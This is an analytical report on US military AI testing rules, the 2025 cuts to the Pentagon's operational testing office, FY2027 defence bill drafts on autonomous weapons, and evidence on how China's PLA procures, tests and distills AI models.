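The testing requirements cover more weapons than the senior review does, because they also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. After a software change, testers must check that it has not introduced new faults. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so its effect on a schedule depends almost entirely on how much proof the reviewers want.

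The number of weapons that have been through the senior review is not public. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals, but these go to its defence committees. The number reviewed is probably small, because the exemptions cover most of the weapons that American forces are known to use with some autonomy. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, for example, need no senior review.

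### Whether the review slowed anything

If engineers avoid designs that would trigger a review, the review can cause delay without rejecting any weapon. Some evidence suggests this happened. Gregory Allen, a former official in the Pentagon's AI office, wrote in 2022 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that confusion about the directive was widespread, even inside the department, and that many people mistook it for a ban. When the 2023 revision came out, Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory and later ran the Pentagon office behind the revision, stressed that it prohibited no particular kind of weapon.

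If the belief in a ban held back autonomous weapons, the remedy is clearer wording rather than weaker tests. There is little evidence that the review itself held any back. Drones that lock on to a target after a pilot has chosen it, as many in Ukraine do, count as semi-autonomous, so the Pentagon could have bought them without a senior review. Replicator began seven months after the 2023 revision, and press reports blamed its delays on prices, factories and software. But the review may have deterred contractors from proposing some weapons, which would have left no record.

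The directive has a clearer influence on which weapons get built. A designer can avoid the senior review by having an operator choose each target. This has little drawback when the radio link works, but a drone that has lost its link over the Pacific cannot receive the operator's choice. Designers therefore have to weigh quicker approval against the risk that jamming will make the weapon useless, and the number of systems fielded would not show which they chose.

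The boundary between a weapon and a tool that advises people matters even more. A drone that selects one target by itself may need six senior signatures, but Maven needs none, however many targets it ranks, because a person approves each strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the definitions rather than replacing them, because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

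### The cut to the testing office

The directive changed little in 2025, but the office that oversees operational testing, DOT&E, changed a great deal. In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Citing an internal review, he argued that the surplus work made it harder to get good weapons to the troops quickly. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

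One reasonable argument for a smaller office is that a central office can duplicate the work of the services' own test agencies when it reviews the same plans. Another is that officials in Washington cannot examine every version of a product that changes each month.

Critics answered that the services' testers work for the organisations that want the weapons. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be too few to oversee critical programmes. CNN reported that the cut came soon after DOT&E had decided to oversee Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The timing made some critics suspicious, but it does not establish a motive. Patriot is better evidence for the critics' case, because the request to release its new software in 2006 left out much of what had gone wrong in the trial.

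GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) provides the best evidence on what followed. It reports the number of authorised civilian posts just before the memorandum, just after it, and in January 2026.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
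| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The office had recovered about a quarter of the lost posts by January. Cyber assessment was almost back to its former size, while land warfare still had only about a quarter of its former posts. These figures count authorised posts, some of which may have been vacant, and exclude military staff.

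The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, which was also well below the 237 listed in 2021. GAO found that several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts do not account for the whole drop.

Even with fewer programmes to oversee, the remaining staff had more to do. The four warfare areas had 62 civilian posts in May 2025, or about 4.3 programmes per post if they shared the whole 2024 list. By January 2026 they had 28 posts, or 6.2 programmes per post with the shorter list. It would have been 9.5 with the old one. This measure is crude because a new bomber takes far more work than a radio, but it fits what DOT&E's staff told the auditors. They said some of them had more programmes than they could handle and some were following weapons outside their expertise.

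GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but it also found practical damage that had little to do with making the office leaner. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the test data repository, so a work stoppage on a support contract interrupted access to the data for about two months. A shortage of secure office space made it harder to oversee classified programmes. The staff warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

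DOT&E's staff also feared that the services could avoid certain operational and live-fire tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a route that lets them prototype or field some systems within about five years without the usual process for major programmes. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programmes on this route. If the fear is justified, the testing rules would move programmes from one purchasing route to another, and the fall in testing would look like growth in the use of a popular new process.

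### How much time the cut could have saved

DOT&E oversees trials that the services mostly run themselves, so cutting its staff saves time only where a programme was waiting for its approval or running extra trials at its request. Time on the test range stays the same unless the services also decide to test less.

The cut could even delay programmes. The law still requires reports on major programmes, and with fewer people to write them, a programme may wait longer for its report or receive a less thorough one. GAO examined the office's capacity for oversight and did not measure how quickly weapons reached their users, so its findings cannot show which effect was larger.

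For AI, the loss of expertise may matter more than the loss of time. The office lost two-thirds of its civilian posts five months after it issued an AI testing manual that did not yet cover generative models. Until someone develops test procedures for those models, each programme that uses a language model has to decide for itself what counts as a good test.

### Waivers and a new order to test

The January 2026 strategy went further than the staff cuts because its Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements directly. This power appears to extend to the senior review of autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09, which requires that review, is Pentagon policy rather than statute. The directive allows a waiver only for urgent military need, but a board created to remove obstacles might accept a weaker reason.

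Congress had already required the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence act, to report when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists this policy among the act's notable provisions. The act also calls for a common framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. The Pentagon adopted its rule of fielding new models within 30 days about a year and a half before that date, so it may field many generations of models before it has an agreed way to assess them.

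The White House issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 6 June (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In the memorandum, President Trump told national security agencies to speed up AI adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But he also ordered rigorous measures, including TEVV, to ensure that their AI is reliable and secure, and called for standard testing methods.

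The two instructions are compatible if the standard tests are quick, or if the barriers are things like duplicate paperwork. They conflict when a necessary test takes longer than the Pentagon's 30 days, and the word "unnecessary" leaves officials to decide which tests are necessary. The emphasis still changed between January, when Hegseth listed testing among the blockers to eliminate, and June, when the president described it as a way to protect American troops.

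The executive order might shorten military testing without lowering its standard. It sets up a voluntary government review of companies' most advanced models before public release. If the Pentagon can use the results, its testers could start out knowing a model's security flaws. They would still need their own trials, because a review of whether a model helps hackers provides little evidence of whether it can tell a tanker from a warship.

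Testing orders also need staff to carry them out. The Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI as of April, according to an October 2026 GAO report described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other matters, including guidance on generative AI.

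When the U.S. Department of Defense published that plan in 2022, it presented responsible AI as a way to "move faster", since clear rules would remove uncertainty and hesitation. Those rules were only partly in place after 2022, so nobody has properly tried the idea, and slow adoption in that period is not evidence against it. The 2026 strategy does not fully explain the unfinished work, because the council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office.

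GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. That is true of much of the plan, such as testing and training, but other parts of responsible AI, such as limits on surveillance, serve the public rather than the user. A commander in a hurry may have no reason of their own to want them.

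### The attempt to put the weapons review into law

The 2023 directive was still current in mid-2026, when both armed services committees were writing changes to it into their drafts of the annual defence bill. The case for a statute, as the advocacy group ARI argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. Since 2024 the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of changes, but lawmakers can only object after the fact.

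In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the senior review into law and add criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft spells out what human judgment requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system must record the targets it selected and the logic behind those selections, and have a fail-safe that returns control to a person. The draft would also bar the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

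The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Its cyber and innovation subcommittee would have the Pentagon rewrite the directive within a year and extend its policies to AI that supports decisions about force, including software for planning operations and recommending targets. The extension would bring Maven under the directive.

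| | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft | House subcommittee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Pentagon policy | Review written into law | Law that orders a new Pentagon policy |
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Weapons, plus AI used in planning and targeting |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an adaptive enemy | Similar criteria in law, with DOT&E responsible for checking them | Testing in proportion to risk, with procedures for fielding changed systems rapidly |
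| Records | None that the public can see | A repository of failures and near misses | Incident reporting, and reports to Congress twice a year on systems approved, restricted or suspended |

A statute would immediately affect speed because the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the review. The House version offers less protection. Another section of it would set a legal objective of deploying new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, subject to all "applicable" testing requirements in law, policy and guidance. A requirement that exists only in policy may no longer be "applicable" if the board waives it.

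That 30-day objective is narrower than Hegseth's rule. It covers centrally managed platforms that serve many parts of the department, and excludes software for a single programme or mission. This fits the argument that office tools should require less proof than targeting software, but staff can use the same platform to draft a leave request and to summarise intelligence on a target.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the House plan for targeting software a "big change". He pointed out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to tell how an AI system reached its decision. William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight but doubted whether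 officials would loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. This is a real weakness of putting technical rules into law, because in practice Congress can amend a defence act only once a year, and a test method for language models may be out of date well before then.

The Senate plan would also require DOT&E to ensure that autonomous systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association notes. Without enough testers to meet the legal duty, the result could be the worst combination for adoption, in which programmes wait for a review that is then too shallow to give users confidence.

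None of this was law by 8 December 2026. A vote to take up the Senate committee's bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and the House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had released a version that day and that the two still disagreed on some points.

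The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several sections on testing in general. One covers the availability of DOT&E's annual reports and the office's deputy directors, senior posts that the 2025 reorganisation eliminated. Another would create a catalogue of test sites and a network of regional test hubs. In the House subcommittee's draft, the catalogue would include university and company sites that the Pentagon could use, which might relieve the shortage of test ranges. A third would amend an alternative testing route for selected programmes, an idea that also appears in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Measures like these could make testing faster, while cutting DOT&E's staff mostly makes testing less independent.

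### Whether adoption sped up

The Pentagon's best evidence of faster adoption is GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform. Hegseth told all staff to start using it when it opened in December 2025. The Pentagon reported 1.1 million users by February 2026 and more than 1.3 million by May, out of about three million people who could use it. By comparison, Maven had about 20,000 users after roughly eight years.

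Most of that growth came in the first two months or so, when the platform gained 1.1 million users. It gained only some 200,000 in the next three. These figures count everyone who has ever used the platform, so they can't fall when people stop using it. The Pentagon reported "tens of millions" of prompts over the first five months. If that means between 20 million and 90 million, the average user entered between 3 and 14 prompts a month. Some people no doubt used it every day, but many can't yet have been using it regularly.

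It is hard to credit even this success to the changes in testing rules. DOT&E oversees weapons and other major programmes, and its manual on AI excluded generative models, so cutting its staff removed no obstacle to chatbots. GenAI.mil also opened a month before Hegseth announced the Barrier Removal Board. The Air Force had given its staff an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, in 2024 under the earlier rules, and some of GenAI.mil's users must have switched from tools like it.

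The seven pace-setting projects are a better test of the strategy because they include weapons and targeting software. They missed their July 2026 deadline, but waivers may still have helped, since the projects might have been even later without them. Six months may also have been unrealistic from the start, in which case the delay reflects the choice of deadline more than the testing rules.

If the Pentagon abolished operational testing, several other causes of delay would remain, including its disorganised data and lengthy security approvals. Purchasing is also slow, even for equipment without AI. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes Hegseth's memorandum to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones.

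If these steps happen at the same time as testing, shortening the tests may save no time. Suppose a tool needs three months of trials and five months for its security approval, and both begin on the same day. Cutting the trials to one month still leaves the unit waiting five months. If the approval can begin only after the trials end, the same cut saves two months. Officials therefore need a programme's full schedule to tell whether testing delays it.

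### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over contract terms, not testing rules, caused one of the most serious interruptions to the Pentagon's use of AI. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", which, according to Klare, essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute was in federal court by September, and many agencies were still using Claude in some way.

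Part of the disagreement was about reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. An agreed testing standard could have helped the two sides specify how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon, and then measure whether it was. It would not have settled who should decide, or whether surveillance that works well is acceptable.

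The dispute also made testing more urgent, because what Maven's users know about Claude's errors is a poor guide to a replacement model's errors. Requiring the same tests for every supplier's model would make it quicker to change suppliers. The June memorandum makes such changes more likely, because it lets the government end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

### What cannot be inferred without a comparison group

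To find out whether less oversight speeds up fielding, researchers would have to know how long fielding would have taken under the old rules. The obvious comparison is between programmes that left DOT&E's oversight list in 2025 and those that stayed on it. In an invented example, the average time from contract to first use falls from 20 months to 14 for the programmes that left, and from 20 to 16 for those that stayed. If researchers looked only at the programmes that left, they would attribute the whole six-month reduction to the change in oversight. But the programmes that stayed also became four months faster, perhaps because funding or software improved for everybody, so the change in oversight explains at most two months.

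Even the two months might not be an effect of the cuts. DOT&E did not choose which programmes to drop at random, and if it dropped those that were nearly finished or carried little risk, they would have moved faster anyway. The cuts also affected the programmes that stayed under oversight, because the people overseeing them had larger workloads. Those programmes' four-month gain could be partly due to lighter scrutiny, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of the cuts.

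The cuts' effect on speed is easier to measure than their effect on faults, because the Pentagon finds faults by testing. If ten systems had one serious fault each, thorough trials might find eight of the faults before fielding and hurried trials only four. A count of faults in the test reports would then make the systems with hurried trials look better, although six of them would have reached the troops with an undetected fault. Some of those faults might stay hidden until a war. One would therefore expect a year with few reported problems after the cuts, whether or not they did harm.

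The Pentagon could run a randomised trial of lighter testing for low-risk software. It might take office and planning tools that are ready for release and randomly assign each one to either a short automated check or the usual process. It would then record when each tool reached its users, how many still used it after six months, and what went wrong. If the time to release typically varies by about four months either way, the trial would need roughly 64 tools in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-month difference. The total of about 128 tools is a large share of the 200 or more AI activities on the Pentagon's classified list, which suggests that such a trial could detect a big effect but would probably miss a small one.

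It could not do the same for weapons, because testing half the sample less would put lives at risk. The records that Congress has proposed would help most there. The House subcommittee's bill would make the Pentagon measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise and deploy AI on its shared platforms, and report each year through 2030. The bill's separate reports on weapons and targeting software would show how many systems reviewers had approved, restricted or suspended, a figure that has been missing since 2012. But none of these reports would include how often units use a system after they receive it, so they would measure fielding better than adoption.

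## Evidence on how China's military adopts and tests AI

Congress can order the Pentagon to report how many weapons it has reviewed and how long the reviews took, but no outside body can demand the same of the PLA. Researchers therefore rely on what the PLA publishes for its own purposes. These sources are good evidence of what the PLA wants and what Chinese experts worry about, but poor evidence of whether any unit regularly uses an AI system.

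### What outsiders can observe

| Source | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | Problems that officers, engineers and academics discuss | Whether units have those problems now |
| Requests for proposals | What a PLA buyer wanted, and by when | Whether anyone delivered it |
| Contract awards | Who won, and often the price | Whether the product worked or stayed in use |
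| Patents and technical papers | Methods that researchers tried | Whether the work left the laboratory |
| Parades and exercises | Equipment that exists | How it performs without a script |
| Speeches and official newspapers | What leaders want officers to do | How far officers comply |

Some of these sources make the PLA look stronger than it is. The parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul of CSET, warns that Chinese state media may exaggerate what such machines can do. Company marketing may exaggerate too. Taipei Times (2025) mentions a defence contractor that advertises its use of AI chips from Huawei, a Chinese technology company.

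Journal articles may understate China's progress, because an author who wants research funding has a reason to say that China is behind. American officials have a similar reason to say that China is ahead.

### Intelligentised warfare

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatisation connects them through data links and networks. Intelligentisation, the latest phase, adds AI. In 2017 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the PLA to achieve basic mechanisation by 2020 and to speed up intelligentisation.

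Chinese strategists expect this last phase to bring intelligentised warfare, in which AI would help to find targets, predict an enemy's moves, choose a plan and control large numbers of uncrewed vehicles. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has published no official guidance on the concept and deliberately keeps its definitions vague. Outsiders therefore cannot say what the PLA would have to field to achieve it.

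Chinese scholars describe modern war as a "systems confrontation" that requires "systems destruction warfare", according to *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024). In this view, each side's sensors, command posts, networks and weapons form a single system. A side wins by disabling the parts of the enemy's system that the rest depend on, such as a communications hub, without having to sink every ship. AI would combine reports from satellites, ships and drones, identify the most important parts of the enemy's system, and help commanders strike them before they move or recover.

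The PLA's own system would also have to work, which makes testing harder. If a strike needs ten parts to work, and each works 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, the strike succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the Chinese authors whom Bresnick read want manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test each part separately and then test the connected system. A drone, for example, would need trials on its own and then in a swarm.

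Senior officers regard intelligentisation as a chance to overtake the United States. Liu Guozhi, a general formerly on the staff of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called it a "rare opportunity". The military's newspaper, PLA Daily, still promotes the idea. Its November 2026 article on how AI adds to military power, *浅析AI赋能机理*, described AI as changing the way wars are won and affecting every stage of an operation.

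### What Chinese experts said was wrong

Bresnick searched the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest academic database, for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon" and "deterrence". He read 130 relevant articles and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 had no listed affiliation.

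The complaints about data are the most concrete. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it, so other parts of the force could not train their systems on it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for more than four decades and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat. A model trained on those exercises might behave differently in battle. Some added that even combat data would be hard to label because people often can't be sure afterwards what a sensor detected.

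The PLA has hardly any data from war. This is a worse problem than the Pentagon's, which is that much of its data comes from a different kind of war from the one it is preparing for. The shortage affects testers as well as developers, because testers need realistic cases that the developers have not seen.

Sensors were another worry. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China made many kinds of sensor, but that their quality was well below that of the best foreign makers. Others said that Chinese forces struggled to tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters and that their underwater sensors were not good enough. Some proposed using very large numbers of sensors to make up for poor quality. That would help if the sensors made different errors, but not if fog or a decoy caused the same error in all of them.

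The Chinese authors also distrusted AI itself. They described it as fragile, hard to explain and easy to deceive, and they worried that officers would either ignore its advice or rely on it too much. Bresnick reports their view that these weaknesses would make soldiers less likely to use a system effectively, or at all. They were making this argument to other Chinese defence experts, and American critics of hasty adoption make it too.

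They complained that weapons developers worked in "scattered and chaotic conditions" and that work on standards for intelligent weapons had barely begun. They also wrote that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, that trials were expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that testers lacked standards to guide them. Some testers didn't know how to measure a system's intelligence.

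The study can't show how common these worries are, because it selected the 59 articles for discussing obstacles, which the other 71 did not discuss. Six of the seven pairs of search terms concerned deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which may have brought in authors who already feared that AI would cause a crisis. Bresnick reasonably counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, since openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, but a call for better test sites might come from an institute that hopes to build one. The articles predate the spread of capable language models, so their claims about what AI can't do are out of date, though their complaints about paper records and missing standards may still be accurate.

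*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, found much less caution. The researchers read every article in the same database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title, and used software to count words. The 140 articles dated from 1988 to 2022 and contained more than 800,000 characters. They overwhelmingly urged China to adopt military AI soon. A rare exception, by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

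The article that other Chinese authors had cited most was about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University, who co-wrote it, said elsewhere that China should not be eager for quick success but could not sit still either. He feared that a military that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because a war might come first. This is the best argument that a short lead matters, and Hu made it ten years before Hegseth's memorandum.

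The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a Chinese author can want the PLA to adopt AI quickly and also want better tests for its missiles. The American commission of 2021 likewise wanted both speed and assurance.

### Chinese testing standards

Besides its 2022 regulations on equipment trials, the PLA has a large series of national military standards, known by the Chinese initials GJB, that includes a guide to testing military software. But testing ordinary software mostly means comparing it with a specification, and no specification covers everything a trained model will do. Papers in Bresnick's sample therefore called for new standards for testing drone swarms and teams of people and machines, standard datasets for AI-guided missiles, and special sites for testing uncrewed equipment. The PLA may have met some of these requests since 2022, but outsiders might not know because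 many GJB standards are not freely available.

Purchasing documents show what some PLA buyers ask suppliers to prove. Probasco and colleagues found a request for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million that could also identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 per cent accuracy. If the erroneous capture rate measures how often the system wrongly matches two people, a supplier would need about 30 million comparisons without an error to demonstrate it with 95 per cent confidence. Photographs of 7,750 people make 30 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly, although the pairs are not independent.

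No such shortcut exists for a tool that advises a commander. The PLA asked for communications with "high reliability" in a request for a system to coordinate fire and reconnaissance. Testers can't measure whether a system meets that requirement unless the contract adds a number.

Another request sought four models for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, and three benchmark datasets for the same task. A company that won the whole contract would supply both the models and the data for judging them. The Pentagon's manual tries to prevent this by having testers withhold a set of data from the developer.

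Xi has publicly supported testing. In late July 2026, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system". He also called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", according to Varma (2026) in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*. Six months earlier, Hegseth had listed testing among the blockers to eliminate. Xi's speech is weak evidence of what units do, but a Chinese officer who insists on a trial can cite it in support.

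The PLA also uses open contests. Xie and Li (2026) report in *首届"智管杯"部队装备精细化管理算法应用大赛举办* that the first competition for algorithms that manage units' equipment held its final in Changsha on 4 December 2026. A contest lets a buyer compare products directly, as the Pentagon does in its Drone Dominance programme. But keeping track of equipment is closer to office work than to combat, so good results there would be weak evidence about weapons.

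### Rapid trials since 2023

The PLA has been buying many small AI projects. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It made 1,249 awards from May to December 2024, a fifth more than the 1,039 it made in the same months of 2023. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That is enough for a prototype but not for a weapons programme. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons among their 9,000 documents, and they suggest that the PLA may expect little of any single project.

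The PLA's AI suppliers include both new and established organisations. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Most of these companies were fairly young. But 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector, and a company that reports no links to the state may still have some. The PLA also excludes many start-ups by requiring bidders to have operated for at least three years. It doesn't always apply this requirement to the developers of the technology, and has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023.

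PLA units showed interest in DeepSeek soon after its R1 model became famous in January 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a request that March from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber-training system that would work with DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack". In May a PLA laboratory asked for 16 advanced, US-restricted Nvidia chips for research using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, another Chinese company. In August a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of such documents over six months of 2025.

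The PLA has since shown interest in other companies' models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two US congressional committees reported that the PLA had explored running several Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and power AI agents. The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, which gives them a reason to stress its military uses.

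If the supplier in the Anhui request took three to six months, as many PLA contracts require, the unit would have received its system five to eight months after R1's release at the earliest. That is much longer than the 30 days in the Pentagon's rule, although the comparison is rough because the American figure is a target and the Chinese one is an estimate from a single request.

Chinese military researchers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) gives the results of a July 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed more than 60 of the papers and said the researchers wanted to transfer the American models' reasoning,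 which is harder to teach than correct answers.

Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive source code but did not consider outside models suitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media.

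Two other papers describe uses of distillation closer to combat. In one, the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video after losing contact with its operator. In the other, the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in simulated operations at sea. Reuters names no American model in either case, so the papers are evidence that the PLA uses distillation, but not that it derived these systems from American AI. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when Unit 96941's paper appeared in 2025, so that paper doesn't show that the PLA had access to the best American technology.

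Distillation is now common in Chinese industry too. The government encourages it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, according to a second Reuters review, which covered more than 300 documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The PLA can therefore hire civilian engineers who already know the method.

Distillation makes a model cheaper to build, but a distilled model, like the compressed ones in *WARBENCH*, needs its own tests because it may match the original model on the training examples and differ elsewhere. Anthropic told Reuters that a distilled model may also lose the original's safeguards.

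### Whether China fields faster by testing less

The short deadlines and civilian products suggest that the PLA will field AI quickly. *China's AI Arsenal* argues that rapid trials will speed up the PLA's learning even if some systems fail, and that China is relying on many small improvements instead of waiting for a breakthrough. However, none of the CSET studies measured how much testing the PLA does. It might run two years of trials after a three-month prototype contract, or none, so the studies don't show whether the PLA gains speed by testing less.

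Buying many cheap prototypes makes good testing more important. Suppose one prototype in ten is useful. A buyer that orders 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one useful system and, at the PLA's average price, spends about $5 million. On average, 2 of the 20 will be useful. If a quick trial passes 80 per cent of the useful prototypes and 20 per cent of the others, fewer than a third of those that pass will be useful. If a better trial passes only 5 per cent of the others, that share rises to 64 per cent. If the PLA skipped careful tests, it would still get its prototypes quickly but would have trouble telling which to keep.

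Other evidence suggests that the PLA will be slow to use what it buys. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from using AI decision aids well, and that it may not have enough people with the right skills. In the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024), Larry Wortzel describes a military struggling to balance political control with technological progress. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and the party's control weakens if a machine, or a junior officer with a machine's advice, can act without waiting for orders.

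China's public position is that people will stay in control of weapons. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that the PLA's newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders. Lim doubts that the PLA can keep this promise.

Distrust of officers could also speed up adoption. *China's AI Arsenal* reports that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may see AI as a way to make up for officers who have little experience of battle. They could then order decision aids into headquarters sooner than a military that trusts its officers more. But officers who struggle to plan will also find it hard to recognise when an AI's plan is bad, just as Patriot's crews lacked the training to catch its software's errors. If the PLA buys AI to compensate for weak officers, the AI has to be reliable without their help,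 and showing this takes more testing.

The evidence that the PLA adopts AI quickly mostly concerns different systems from the evidence of delays. Translation, document drafting and security cameras need little military data, have civilian versions and do limited harm when they fail, so the PLA can probably adopt them quickly. Targeting and command software needs data the PLA lacks, links between services that don't share data well, and permission from leaders who are reluctant to give up control. The US military shows a similar division. More than a million people tried its chatbots within months, while its pace-setting projects missed their first deadline.

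### Whether Chinese authors notice American testing rules

American testing standards can influence China only if people there notice them. Chinese authors pay close attention to the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 articles, and 90 of them mention the United States. Together, the articles mention it more often than all other countries combined. China's government also seems to have drawn on American policy. The White House published two reports on AI policy in 2016, and China issued its own national plan in July 2017. Some analysts have found close similarities between the American and Chinese documents, from broad aims to detailed recommendations.

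But the Chinese authors seem to pay more attention to American ambitions than to American rules. The words that most often appeared next to "US" included "research", "navy", "combat" and "proposes", and the study reports none about testing.

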